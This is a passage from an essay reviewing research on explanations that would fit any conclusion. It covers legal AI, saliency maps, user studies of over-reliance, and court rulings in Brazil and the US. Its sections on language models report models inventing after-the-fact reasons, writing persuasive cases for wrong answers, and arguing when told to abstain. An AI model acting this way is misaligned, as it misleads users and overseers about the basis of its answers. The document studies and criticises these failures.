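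Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, warns that explanations added after a decision may mislead users about its actual basis, which could deny them due process. He cites a paper on Split Up as an example of the opposite view. The 1993 result supports Branting, at least where users take the legal reasons as a description of the program. The problem also seems to persist in newer systems. Chen et al. (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, measured which combinations of phrases drove language models' legal judgments and reported that a significant portion may be misleading or irrelevant even when the judgment looks correct.

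### Heat maps that fit two labels

Claim-insensitive explanations also occur in image recognition, where a saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a program's label. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) includes two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". Comparing them is a swap test with two outputs, and the maps failed it because they looked almost the same. They showed roughly where the dog was, which is useful but gives no reason to prefer "husky" to "flute".

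A year earlier, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had changed the network instead of the label. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and checked whether the maps changed. Simple gradient maps did, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed, so they could hardly have been explaining what the network had learned.

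In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) traced part of the problem to the methods' mathematics. Most of the methods they studied produced maps that didn't depend on the network's later layers, which do much of the processing that distinguishes one label from another.

Other researchers then questioned the check. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the failures came from the choice of images and tasks and weren't necessarily the methods' fault. Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that uninformative maps could easily score well. A map of random speckles changes whenever anything changes, so it scores well on a test that measures change. Step 6 of the swap test has the same weakness, which is why the test needs step 7.

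### Measuring what a written rationale adds

Language researchers have tried to automate something like step 7. They train an evaluator, a model that reads a rationale and predicts the label it was meant to support. If the rationale improves the prediction, it carries information about the label. The obvious way to cheat is to repeat the label, as in "The husband should get 65% because 65% is the right share for him," which lets the evaluator predict 65% perfectly.

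*REV* (2022) deals with this by comparing the rationale $R$ with a vacuous one, $B$, which just joins the facts and the label into a sentence. The score is the information that $R$ adds about the label $Y$ once the evaluator has $B$:

$$\mathrm{REV}(R) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B).$$

The subscript $\mathcal{V}$ means that information counts only if the evaluator can use it. The line about contributions should score close to zero because it adds nothing to "the husband gets 65%" that would help anyone predict 65%.

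*RORA* (2024) points out a weakness in this. Because $B$ already states the label, the evaluator may have almost no uncertainty left for a good rationale to remove. In the deposit example, "the landlord keeps $200" reduces the uncertainty from 1.58 bits to zero, so the useful sentence about the carpet's age appears to add nothing. RORA identifies the part of the rationale that leaks the label and trains the evaluator not to rely on it. This serves the same purpose as the blanking in step 5, but can also catch leaks that a person might miss.

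A trained evaluator is worse for this test than a human reader who is new to the system, because it could learn that the phrase "having regard to" goes with 65% and so find information that no user would notice. Both measures test whether a rationale fits the label it was written for, so a rationale for the wrong label can also score well.

### Language models that argue for any answer

A language model's explanation usually changes with its answer. If a lawyer asks it to justify a 65% share for the husband, it might write about the inheritance he put into the house. If she asks it to justify 50%, it might write about the wife's years at home with the children. Each explanation would give a good reason for its figure, and a reader could probably tell which figure went with which. The model would pass the swap test, but the lawyer would learn very little about whether 65% is right.

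An explanation can carry a lot of information about the output but almost none about whether the output is correct. Suppose the deposit program's right answer is $200, and landlords accept 80% of its explanations for $200 and 80% of its explanations for $800. They would then accept 80% of the wrong advice, just as they would if the two explanations were identical. The explanations would help only if the one for $800 were noticeably weaker than the one for $200.

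Several legal studies have had models argue for an assigned side. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Some models wrote arguments for each side, and others read the arguments and decided the cases. According to Legal Futures, the stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average across 20 systems, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the advocate's quality made no difference. The models could therefore argue either side, and the result depended partly on which model was arguing.

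This would worry me less if it happened only in cases like these, where each side had a respectable argument that human barristers would also have found.

 Zhang's trade-secrets study tested cases where no respectable argument existed.

Zhang, Gray and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, gave eight models a trade secrets dispute and two precedents, each described by a list of legally relevant factors. The models had to argue for the plaintiff from one precedent, answer for the defendant from the other, and then reply for the plaintiff. They were told to stop if the dispute shared no factors with either precedent, which was true in 30 of the 90 sets of cases. Most of the models wrote an argument anyway. When an argument was possible, the same models were over 90% accurate at avoiding invented factors, so they could read the lists well enough but either didn't recognise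 when there was no case to make or didn't act on it.

Telling a model to be even-handed may not fix this. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found that models assigned a role in the prompt wrote legal summaries that favoured that role, even when they were also told to be balanced.

Training can encourage the habit too. *JPO* (2026), a method for predicting criminal judgments, used a "teacher" model to write example reasoning for a smaller model to learn from. The teacher could see the correct judgment, and in early experiments it worked backwards from it. Requiring the teacher to reason forwards from the facts improved the smaller model's predictions of sentences, and also made them respond more consistently when lawyers edited a decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs. This suggests that models learn less well from reasons written to fit a known answer, even when the answer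 is right.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts fixed and changed the legal authority, to see whether the verdict would follow. For example, they asked whether the same facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether they violated Article 3, which prohibits torture. They tested seven models on four sets of legal tasks. The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, but their verdicts changed much less reliably:

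| Task | What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights and US Supreme Court cases | The article or area of law in question | 30% to 77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The contractual obligation | 43% to 50% |
| Choosing a US case's holding | The name of the cited precedent | 0% to 22% |

Many of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, since facts can violate both articles or neither. The confidentiality agreements where the right answer differed between the two obligations are better evidence. Verdicts changed in 50% to 67% of these cases, so a third to a half stayed the same when they should have changed, though there were only 12 such cases per model. The precedent result is weaker evidence, because the models may have been able to identify the holding from the rest of the excerpt without the name.

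Rewording the human-rights question without changing its meaning also altered 14% to 23% of verdicts, so some of the apparent sensitivity to the law was instability. All seven models were open-weight, with at most 70 billion parameters, and well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the rates for stronger models could be quite different. Still, a correct citation in these models' answers was poor evidence that the verdict depended on it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) concludes that evaluators should check whether an authority supports the particular claim, as well as whether it exists.

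There is evidence, however, that legal material can affect what models decide. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) gave seven models cases on freedom of assembly, with and without material on the European Court of Human Rights' doctrine. Retrieving relevant doctrine brought both the outcomes and the reasons closer to the court's. But the study had 13 test cases, and reasons that resemble the court's don't show that a model would have struggled to justify the opposite result.

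Outside law, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment that works as a swap test in which the output varied by chance. A prompt told a model to choose secretly from ten options. Every run had the same transcript up to that point, so no particular choice existed yet, and the later answers were spread across the ten. The model then gave an explanation to fit whichever option it had named. When the researchers put both a secret choice and a reason for it into the transcript beforehand, the model gave that reason. The model could therefore report an existing reason, but it also made one up when there was none to report. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites similar research on people, who gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes experimenters had covertly altered.

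Models' explanations of their own answers still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that they help predict what a model will do in other cases, but also reports some bad failures. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned over $50,000 and gave occupation as the main factor. It predicted the opposite for a person with the same occupation but a different race and marital status. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at identifying changes to a text that would alter their own decisions. However, one way of prompting for a rationale made the explanations less faithful, even though they looked more human.

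*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) provides the best evidence that models do not argue equally well for right and wrong answers. When a model's prediction was wrong, its explanation mentioned more words that pointed to a competing label. A careful reader could in principle notice this, but the researchers detected it with a separate classifier that had learned which words went with which label, and ordinary readers have no such tool. In an experiment with users, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that ordinary explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

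Models are less able to defend a wrong answer when a program checks each step. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), models had to write logical proofs that a computer could verify. When the prompt pointed them towards the wrong conclusion, they mostly failed to produce a proof or answered "uncertain". Some errors still got through, including one where the model translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The checker could reject a bad proof because the premises determined which conclusions followed. The factors in the Family Law Act don't determine whether a husband should get 60% or 65%, so this kind of checker couldn't reject either figure.

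## Experiments on how readers respond to uninformative reasons

An explanation that appears as often with wrong advice as with right advice shouldn't change how much a reader believes the advice. But in several experiments, people trusted or accepted more advice when it came with empty reasons. In others they didn't, and few of the experiments counted how often people accepted wrong advice.

### What stock text does to errors

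Let $R$ stand for right advice, $W$ for wrong advice and $E$ for the explanation. Bayes' rule, written as odds, gives

$$\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(W\mid E)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(E\mid W)}.$$

If a program makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right, the odds that any one of them is right are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. An explanation doesn't change those odds if it is equally likely to appear whether the recommendation is right or wrong. A claim-insensitive explanation meets this condition for any reader who already knows the facts of the case, because those facts alone determine its text.

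Readers may respond to an explanation even if it would be the same whatever the conclusion. In the first column below, they accept 70% of the recommendations when the program gives no reasons. In the second, stock text raises this to 90% for right and wrong recommendations alike. In the third, a more useful explanation persuades readers to accept more of the right recommendations but no more of the wrong ones.

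| | No explanation | Stock text | Useful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 56 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| All recommendations accepted | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Share of accepted recommendations that are wrong | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Correct decisions (right accepted or wrong rejected) | 62 | 74 | 82 |

The stock text leads readers to accept 16 more right recommendations and four more wrong ones. Several common measures don't show the increase in wrong acceptances. Overall acceptance is 90 in both of the last two columns, and the share of accepted recommendations that are wrong stays at 20% with stock text. Correct decisions rise from 62 to 74, because the program is usually right and readers do better by following it more often. A developer could truthfully advertise that improvement. The harm becomes visible when the 20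 wrong recommendations are examined separately, since readers reject six of them without the stock text and only two with it.

The gain in correct decisions depends on the program's accuracy. If half of its recommendations were wrong, readers would make 50 correct decisions out of 100 with or without the stock text.

Accepting more advice can be reasonable. A first-time user of a program might take a reference to the right statute as a sign that its developers knew some law. That is a fair inference about the program in general, but it doesn't show that any particular figure is correct.

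### From a photocopier to a nutrition app

In the best-known experiment on empty reasons, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier and asked them to let a researcher go first. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the researcher had five pages to copy, a bare request succeeded 60% of the time. Adding "because I'm in a rush" raised this to 94%, and adding "because I have to make copies" raised it to 93%, although everyone using a photocopier has to make copies.

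The empty reason failed when the researcher had 20 pages to copy. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises the psychologists' explanation that people consider the content of a reason carefully only when something prompts them to. A long wait is such a prompt, and the division of a house presumably is too, since a spouse who stands to lose $40,000 has far more cause to examine a reason than someone who will lose a minute. But careful reading helps only if the reader can tell that the reason is empty, which is harder with "past contributions are rewarded" than with "I have to make copies". The experiment also concerned a favour, so participants had no wrong advice to accept.

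Eiband's team adapted the small request to software. They gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose four to six kilograms. The mother liked salad least and preferred to avoid it if this wouldn't affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended salad and offered two alternatives. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones. For example, the app asked for the mother's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". The third got explanations that mentioned calories and nutritional values, along with the app's certainty about its recommendation.

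| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in stated trust is large even for such small groups. The salad result is weaker, because a gap as large as 0 versus 4 would occur by chance about 9% of the time if the explanations had no effect.

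The supposedly empty text also contained some information. Participants read that "you will reach the best result" by following the recommendation, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The mention of the algorithm gives no reason, but the promise of the best result matters a good deal to someone weighing a dislike of salad against a diet. All four people in that group who chose the salad explained that they wanted the best result for the mother. Salad was also a reasonable choice, so the study couldn't measure over-reliance.

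*The Drawback of Insight* (2024) describes a larger experiment that comes closer to a swap test. In it, 225 people said how much they agreed with an AI system's labels for 60 images, 48 of which were labelled correctly. One group saw partially claim-insensitive reasons, built from a fixed template. A correct label might come with "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy", and a wrong one with "This is a medal because it looks like a medal".

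Shymanski and colleagues report that the template strongly increased agreement compared with no explanation, which fits the photocopier result. But four fifths of the labels were right, so the rise in average agreement could come mostly from people accepting more correct labels, and doesn't by itself show that they accepted more of the 12 wrong ones.

### Satisfied readers who learned nothing

Empty reasons can do harm in another way if people are meant to learn from them. For *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen recruited about 100 online workers to solve chess puzzles with help from an AI assistant. During practice, the assistant answered each mistake by recommending the right move. Some people got only the recommendation. Others also got an empty reason, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook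 with your pawn". (A fork attacks two pieces at once.) Everyone then took a test without the assistant. The scores reward solving a puzzle quickly and in few moves:

| Reasons given in practice | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People who read empty reasons did significantly better during practice than people who read none. On the test, they did significantly worse than people who had read useful reasons. The researchers suspect that the empty reasons gave people confidence in the assistant, and then in themselves, without teaching them anything they could use on their own.

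In the final survey, satisfaction and ratings of how much the explanations had helped didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. The researchers had expected people to prefer an empty reason to none, but the data didn't support this. The test comparison includes only 70 people because the researchers excluded attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes.

Their larger follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction*, is closer to Split Up. It had 189 people choose when fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments over fewer years, so the best age depends partly on how long the person will live. One of the empty explanations was that each spouse's benefit level, age and lifespan "work together to determine the best times to file". Like Split Up's warrant, this names the relevant factors without showing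 which conclusion they support, so it would fit any filing age. The useful version explained that both spouses had short lifespans and should therefore file earlier, so it would have had to change if the advice had been to file later.

On the test, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 2.87 years for people who had read no explanations and 3.05 years for people who had read empty ones. Only the difference between the useful and empty groups was statistically significant. Yet those two groups were equally satisfied with the assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

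This comparison is a little unfair to Split Up. The participants could already see the relevant factors in a table, so a sentence listing them contained nothing new. A divorcing husband might learn something from such a list, though. The assistant's advice was always right in both experiments, so they measured learning and satisfaction but not over-reliance.

### Citations as empty backing

Citations can be as uninformative as stated reasons. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For 87 of the people who saw citations, the researchers took the links from other participants' questions, so the links were unrelated to the answers.

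Citations raised trust even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Readers hovered over a link in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with at least one citation, or just under 10%. They trusted the answers they checked less than the others, but this doesn't show that checking lowers trust, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it.

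A random link is a cruder form of backing than the statute Split Up cites, because anyone who hovers over the link can see that its address has no connection to the question. A lawyer who looks up the statute will find a real and relevant provision, so checking would probably reassure her, whatever percentage Split Up gave. The study can't show how much this would affect decisions, because its participants rated answers but didn't act on them.

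### Trust is not the same as reliance

How much people say they trust a system can differ from how much they rely on its advice. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues measured both. They asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. After committing to their guesses, people saw predictions from a supposed AI tool, which the researchers had rigged to be right half the time.

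Half of the participants also saw an explanation for each prediction. The researchers had ChatGPT write two for every song, one explaining why it was a winner and one why it was a loser, each based on a random line of the lyrics. The explanations were therefore specific and plausible but unrelated to how the tool chose its answers. They were more like the output of a language model that can justify any answer than like Split Up's fixed sentences.

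| | No explanation | Bogus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People who ever switched to the tool's answer | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Average rate of switching when the tool disagreed | 8% | 8% |
| Rate of switching from a right guess to a wrong answer | 9% | 7% |
| Median stated trust, from −2 to 2 | −0.55 | −0.22 |

The paper's abstract emphasises that fewer people followed the tool when they had bogus explanations, but the difference was three people, which isn't statistically significant, and the average switching rate was identical. The study therefore gives little reason to think that such explanations reduce agreement, though it does count against the idea that plausible text always increases it. Participants reported slightly more trust when they had explanations, but only 31 people completed that questionnaire.

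The design made an effect in either direction unlikely. People who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up, and these participants had good reason to keep theirs, because their own guesses were right 63% to 70% of the time, against 50% for the tool. One participant noticed that the explanations were plausible individually but contradicted each other across songs. A couple who divorce once could not make that comparison, because they have only one explanation.

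Researchers also use "trust" to mean different things. *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023) quotes an earlier finding by Lai and Tan that extra details, "including irrelevant ones", can improve people's trust in machine predictions. Lai and Tan defined trust as the percentage of predictions that people followed. This measures behaviour, but only as overall acceptance, which is 90% in both of the last two columns of the table of recommendations above.

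People who report more trust in a system can also make better decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people judged the fat content of food with AI advice. Those who also saw explanations reported more trust in the AI (3.56 against 3.17) and gave more correct answers (74% against 68%). Trust ratings alone don't show whether decisions improved, because they can also rise when people catch fewer of a system's mistakes.

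Explanations do not always raise trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that adding explanations, some of them random, to a highly accurate text classifier lowered people's stated trust in it. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) reports an experiment with a system that answered questions about activities in videos. Poor explanations made people disagree with the system more often, even when its answers were right. Those readers could see that something was wrong. Split Up's reasons are correct statements of law about the right subject, so they may not arouse the same suspicion.

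### Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

Several studies published in 2026 looked more directly at mistakes. Palod and colleagues concluded that ordinary explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, but their separate figures for the two are less clear-cut. They gave 125 high-school graduates, in five groups, an AI model's answers to eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong. The researchers chose problems that most participants could follow but not solve, and paid 25 cents for each correct verdict. The fifth group saw arguments for and against each answer, which is a possible remedy. The other four judged as follows:

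| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an explanation arguing for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |

A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working towards its answer. Showing readers the trace left their acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, and showing a summary slightly lowered it. Only the one-sided explanation raised it, by 3.8 percentage points. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and a study would need well over 2,000 per group to detect a difference that small reliably. Acceptance of right answers rose more, by about 14 points with either a trace or a one-sided explanation. This result fits the view that the explanations gave readers some useful information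 about as well as the view that they merely persuaded them.

Palod's team also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. With one-sided explanations, people accepted more of the wrong answers but also many more of the right ones, so false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9%. A reader who saw only the false-trust figures would think that one-sided explanations had reduced over-reliance.

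Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. In 83% of cases, they rated the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the actual trace helpful in only 56.5% of cases. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and their verdicts were right 55.8% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

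Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, found a clearer effect when the advice was wrong. They had 218 people read job applicants' CVs and rate how suitable each applicant was, with help from a program's rating. The program rated three applicants accurately and another three 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how each qualification had affected the program's rating.

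The researchers skewed the charts to match the low ratings. In one chart, an applicant's final grade and English counted against her, although her CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. People who saw charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings than people who didn't, although the researchers had expected such contradictions to help people notice the mistake. The charts made little difference when the ratings were accurate.

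These charts would pass the swap test, since they changed with the output. They also contained errors that a reader could find by looking at the CV on the same page. So an explanation can still increase over-reliance even if it is sensitive to its claim and can be checked. About 40% of the participants had recruiting experience, and the results held when the researchers accounted for this.

Two other studies are more encouraging. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could easily consult the evidence documents, and explanations did not increase over-reliance. People often used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that a language model's explanations helped people check AI answers faster and no less accurately. But people who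 saw these explanations also trusted the AI that gave the answers more, and they relied on it more when an answer was a synthesis.

The results may differ largely because of what readers can check and how easily. A fact-checker can open a document and see whether it contradicts the explanation. Someone checking a property split can confirm that the husband paid the mortgage, but no document states how many percentage points that is worth.

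### Empty text compared with persuasive text

The most direct comparison of empty and persuasive reasons comes from an October 2026 study of AI models. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 model graders to assess answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. There were 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the text that came with the answer. Averaged over the 14 graders, acceptance was:

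| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Vacuous text | 54.5% | 74.9% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning from a different question | 25.5% | 46.0% |

The vacuous text, which referred to "key visual elements" and systematic analysis without mentioning anything in the picture, made the graders very slightly stricter. A plain justification written to support the particular answer made them accept about 13 percentage points more of the wrong answers. The researchers also tried 41 persuasion techniques, but adding these was no more effective on average than the plain justification alone.

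Graders accepted some wrong answers that they had called "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation. They accepted 10% of these answers when shown vacuous text and 36% to 39% when shown plausible text.

Cai and colleagues measured how well the graders could tell right answers from wrong ones, and separately, how readily they accepted answers in general. Plausible explanations clearly made the graders accept answers more readily, but had no clear effect on how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The stock text had a similar effect in the invented example of 100 recommendations, but here the text had to be specific. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, as plausible explanations did not make them accept answers more readily.

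Empty text may therefore be less likely than persuasive text to make readers accept a wrong answer. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) also provides some support, from an experiment in which people judged news headlines and trivia. The title gives the result. The explanations in the experiment gave specific reasons for calling a statement true or false.

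This may not apply to Split Up, for three reasons. Model graders aren't people, and in Eiband's small study people chose the salad equally often with empty and real explanations. The published example of vacuous text also ends with a conclusion offered "with moderate confidence", which might have made a grader more cautious. Finally, that text is emptier than "past contributions are rewarded", so the effect of the Split Up phrase could lie anywhere between those of the vacuous text and the plain justification.

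*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) had two language models assess forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations didn't make the models more accurate on any of five tasks, but did raise their stated confidence. A placebic control indicated that the presence of text mattered more than its content. So empty text raised confidence in one study of models and didn't increase acceptance in another. The experiments with people found the same split between what readers report and what they do.

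One advantage of persuasive text is that it makes specific claims, which a reader who is willing and able to check them can disprove when they are false, as the fact-checkers did with misleading explanations. A diligent reader might therefore do better with persuasive text than with stock text, though it is probably worse for a hurried reader.

### The experiment that is still missing

Most participants in these experiments were online workers, students or other members of the public, and probably very few were legal professionals. A family lawyer might dismiss "past contributions are rewarded" as too obvious to count as a reason, or might find it reassuring because it sounds like the judgments she reads.

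Few of the studies kept one explanation constant across opposing outputs. The trophy-and-medal template comes closest, but mislabelling a trophy has no serious consequences. The Eurovision study explained opposite outcomes for the same song, but it used a different text for each.

A direct test would give every reader the same divorce case, with a clearly wrong percentage for some readers and a sound one for others. Either way, half would see the same Split Up warrant and statute under the figure, and half would see the figure alone. The researchers could then compare the text's effects on acceptance of right and wrong advice. If the stock text raised acceptance of a wrong figure from 70% to 90%, about 60 readers in each of the two wrong-figure groups would usually be enough to detect it. Choosing a clearly wrong figure would be the harder part, since it would have to fall outside the range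 that experienced family lawyers regard as open to a judge.

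## Stock reasons in court decisions

Judges gave reasons that would have suited almost any result long before computer programs did, and some legal systems have had to define this fault in order to forbid it. The usual complaint is about stock reasons, standard wording that a judge uses in many decisions without fitting it to the case. Stock reasons aren't always claim-insensitive, since a common sentence can still support only one side.

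### Brazil's rule against all-purpose reasons

Brazil's 1988 constitution requires judges to give reasons, but many decisions just repeated the reasoning in another document. Cardoso (2025), a Brazilian federal judge, writes in *Fundamentação per relationem e art. 489, § 1º, do CPC* that this practice led the legislature to specify when a judge's reasons don't count.

The result was article 489, paragraph 1, of the 2015 Code of Civil Procedure, which covers every judicial decision from an interim order to an appeal judgment. In the text published by the Câmara dos Deputados (2015), the lower house of Brazil's congress, a decision counts as unreasoned if it:

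- I: cites, reproduces or paraphrases legislation without explaining its connection to the case
- II: uses vague legal concepts without explaining the concrete reason why they apply
- III: invokes reasons that would serve to justify any other decision
- IV: doesn't address every argument raised that could in theory undermine the conclusion
- V: merely invokes a precedent, without identifying its decisive grounds and showing that the case fits them
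- VI: declines to follow a precedent that a party invoked, without distinguishing it or showing that the law has moved on.

Item III is close to the definition of a claim-insensitive explanation, but not identical to it:

| Item III | Claim-insensitivity | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "invokes reasons" | Compares explanations, ignoring the stated result | Little. Neither lets a judge escape by changing only the figure |
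| "that would serve to justify" | The system would have given the same explanation | Item III asks what the reasons could support, so an appeal court can apply it to a single decision. The definition asks what the system would have written, which takes a second run |
| "any other decision" | A different output in the same case | Item III doesn't say whether the other decision is in the same case |

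*Fundamentação das decisões judiciais* (2024), an article in a Brazilian law journal, interprets item III as forbidding generic arguments that a judge could use in other decisions. The most important difference is that item III, on this reading, concerns whether a reason would fit other cases, while the swap test concerns whether it would fit a different result in the same case. Suppose a judge rejects a tenant's claim because "the tenant has produced no evidence of a leak". Thousands of judgments could include that sentence, but it would make no sense in a judgment for the tenant. Now suppose a judge writes, "Considering that Ana and João married in 2004 and own a flat in Recife, I award the flat to Ana." No other couple's judgment could include this sentence, but the same details could introduce an award to João.

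Another problem is that the word "any", read literally, limits item III to reasons that would fit every other decision. A statement about the husband's much larger contributions fits many shares but not 20%, so a court reading item III literally would accept it. Item II may be more useful for discretionary decisions, because it would require a judge who calls a division "just and equitable" to explain concretely why.

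Much of the argument has been about how far a judge may borrow someone else's reasoning. Appeal judges in Brazil often uphold a judgment by adopting its reasons, and a 1995 statute lets small-claims panels do so without copying them out. The Supreme Court had also accepted brief reasons before the new Code. In February 2025, the Superior Court of Justice, which settles the meaning of federal statutes, selected three appeals to decide whether borrowed reasons satisfy article 489. It has since allowed them, provided the judge adds her own reasoning, however brief, about the particular issues in the case.

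Cardoso argues that an appeal judgment breaches item III if it copies the whole of the lower court's judgment. That seems too strict. If the first judge explained how an expert's report proved that a seller had supplied faulty goods, those reasons wouldn't justify a ruling for the seller, even if an appeal court repeated them. The better objection is that copied reasons don't address arguments made after the original judgment. Cardoso gives the example of a losing party who argues for the first time on appeal that the claim was brought too late. A court that only copies the earlier judgment ignores this argument, which is a fault under item IV.

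### "Not entirely credible"

Denise Parker, aged 48, applied for US disability benefits because of chronic pelvic pain, incontinence and asthma. The professionals who examined her all agreed that she was in severe and nearly constant pain. An administrative law judge, the official who hears such claims for the Social Security Administration, found that she could stand and sit for six hours of a working day and denied her the benefits. The judge wrote that Parker's conditions could be expected to produce her symptoms, but that her account of their severity was "not entirely credible".

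The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision. In *Denise Parker v. Michael Astrue*, Judge Posner (2010) called the sentence "meaningless boilerplate" and noted that it had appeared almost word for word in three cases argued that day. The repetition shows that the wording was stock, but not that it was claim-insensitive, because three officials who had each disbelieved a claimant might reasonably say so in the same words.

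Posner's other objection was that "not entirely credible" doesn't show how much of the testimony the official believed. This is much closer to the swap test. If Parker's medical history stayed the same and the finding changed, the sentence would fit equally well whether she could stand and sit for six hours, four hours or two. It would even fit an award of benefits, because someone can exaggerate a little and still be unable to work. It clearly excludes only the finding that everything she said was true.

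The decision also gave some specific reasons, which were bad but, unlike "not entirely credible", could be refuted. The official thought it suspicious that Parker used a cane no doctor had prescribed. Posner replied that canes don't need a prescription and that an occupational therapist had suggested this one.

He also showed how to use a general consideration properly. He wrote that it would be a mistake to conclude that Parker wasn't in pain because no medical test had confirmed it, but sensible to say that the lack of confirmation made her claim less likely to be true. From the second version, a reader can see that the lack of confirmation counts against her claim, and roughly how much.

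By 2012, the agency was using a longer version of the sentence. Christine Bjornson had undergone about nine operations on her brain and spine, and testified that she spent most of the day lying down. A vocational expert testified that she could not do any job if she had to lie down for at least an hour at irregular times during the working day, so the case depended heavily on whether to believe her about lying down. The administrative law judge decided that her residual functional capacity, the agency's term for ability to work, allowed her to do sedentary work. The standard sentence in his decision rejected her statements "to the extent they are inconsistent with the above residual functional capacity assessment".

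In *Christine Bjornson v. Michael Astrue*, Posner (2012) objected that the sentence "gets things backwards". An official normally needs to decide how far to believe a claimant's account of her pain before deciding what work she can do. The sentence implies that the official first decided what work she could do and then used that to decide which of her statements to believe.

Circular explanations usually have to change with their conclusions, but the circular sentence in Bjornson is claim-insensitive because it refers to its conclusion without stating it. "The above assessment" means whatever assessment the official has made. He could have used the same sentence if he had found that she could do heavy lifting, or that she could barely sit. It would arguably fit even if he believed everything she said, since there would then be no inconsistent statements to reject.

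The government's lawyers defended it vigorously as a "template" that overworked officials couldn't do without. When the court asked the government's lawyer what it meant, he admitted he didn't know.

### When the decision survives

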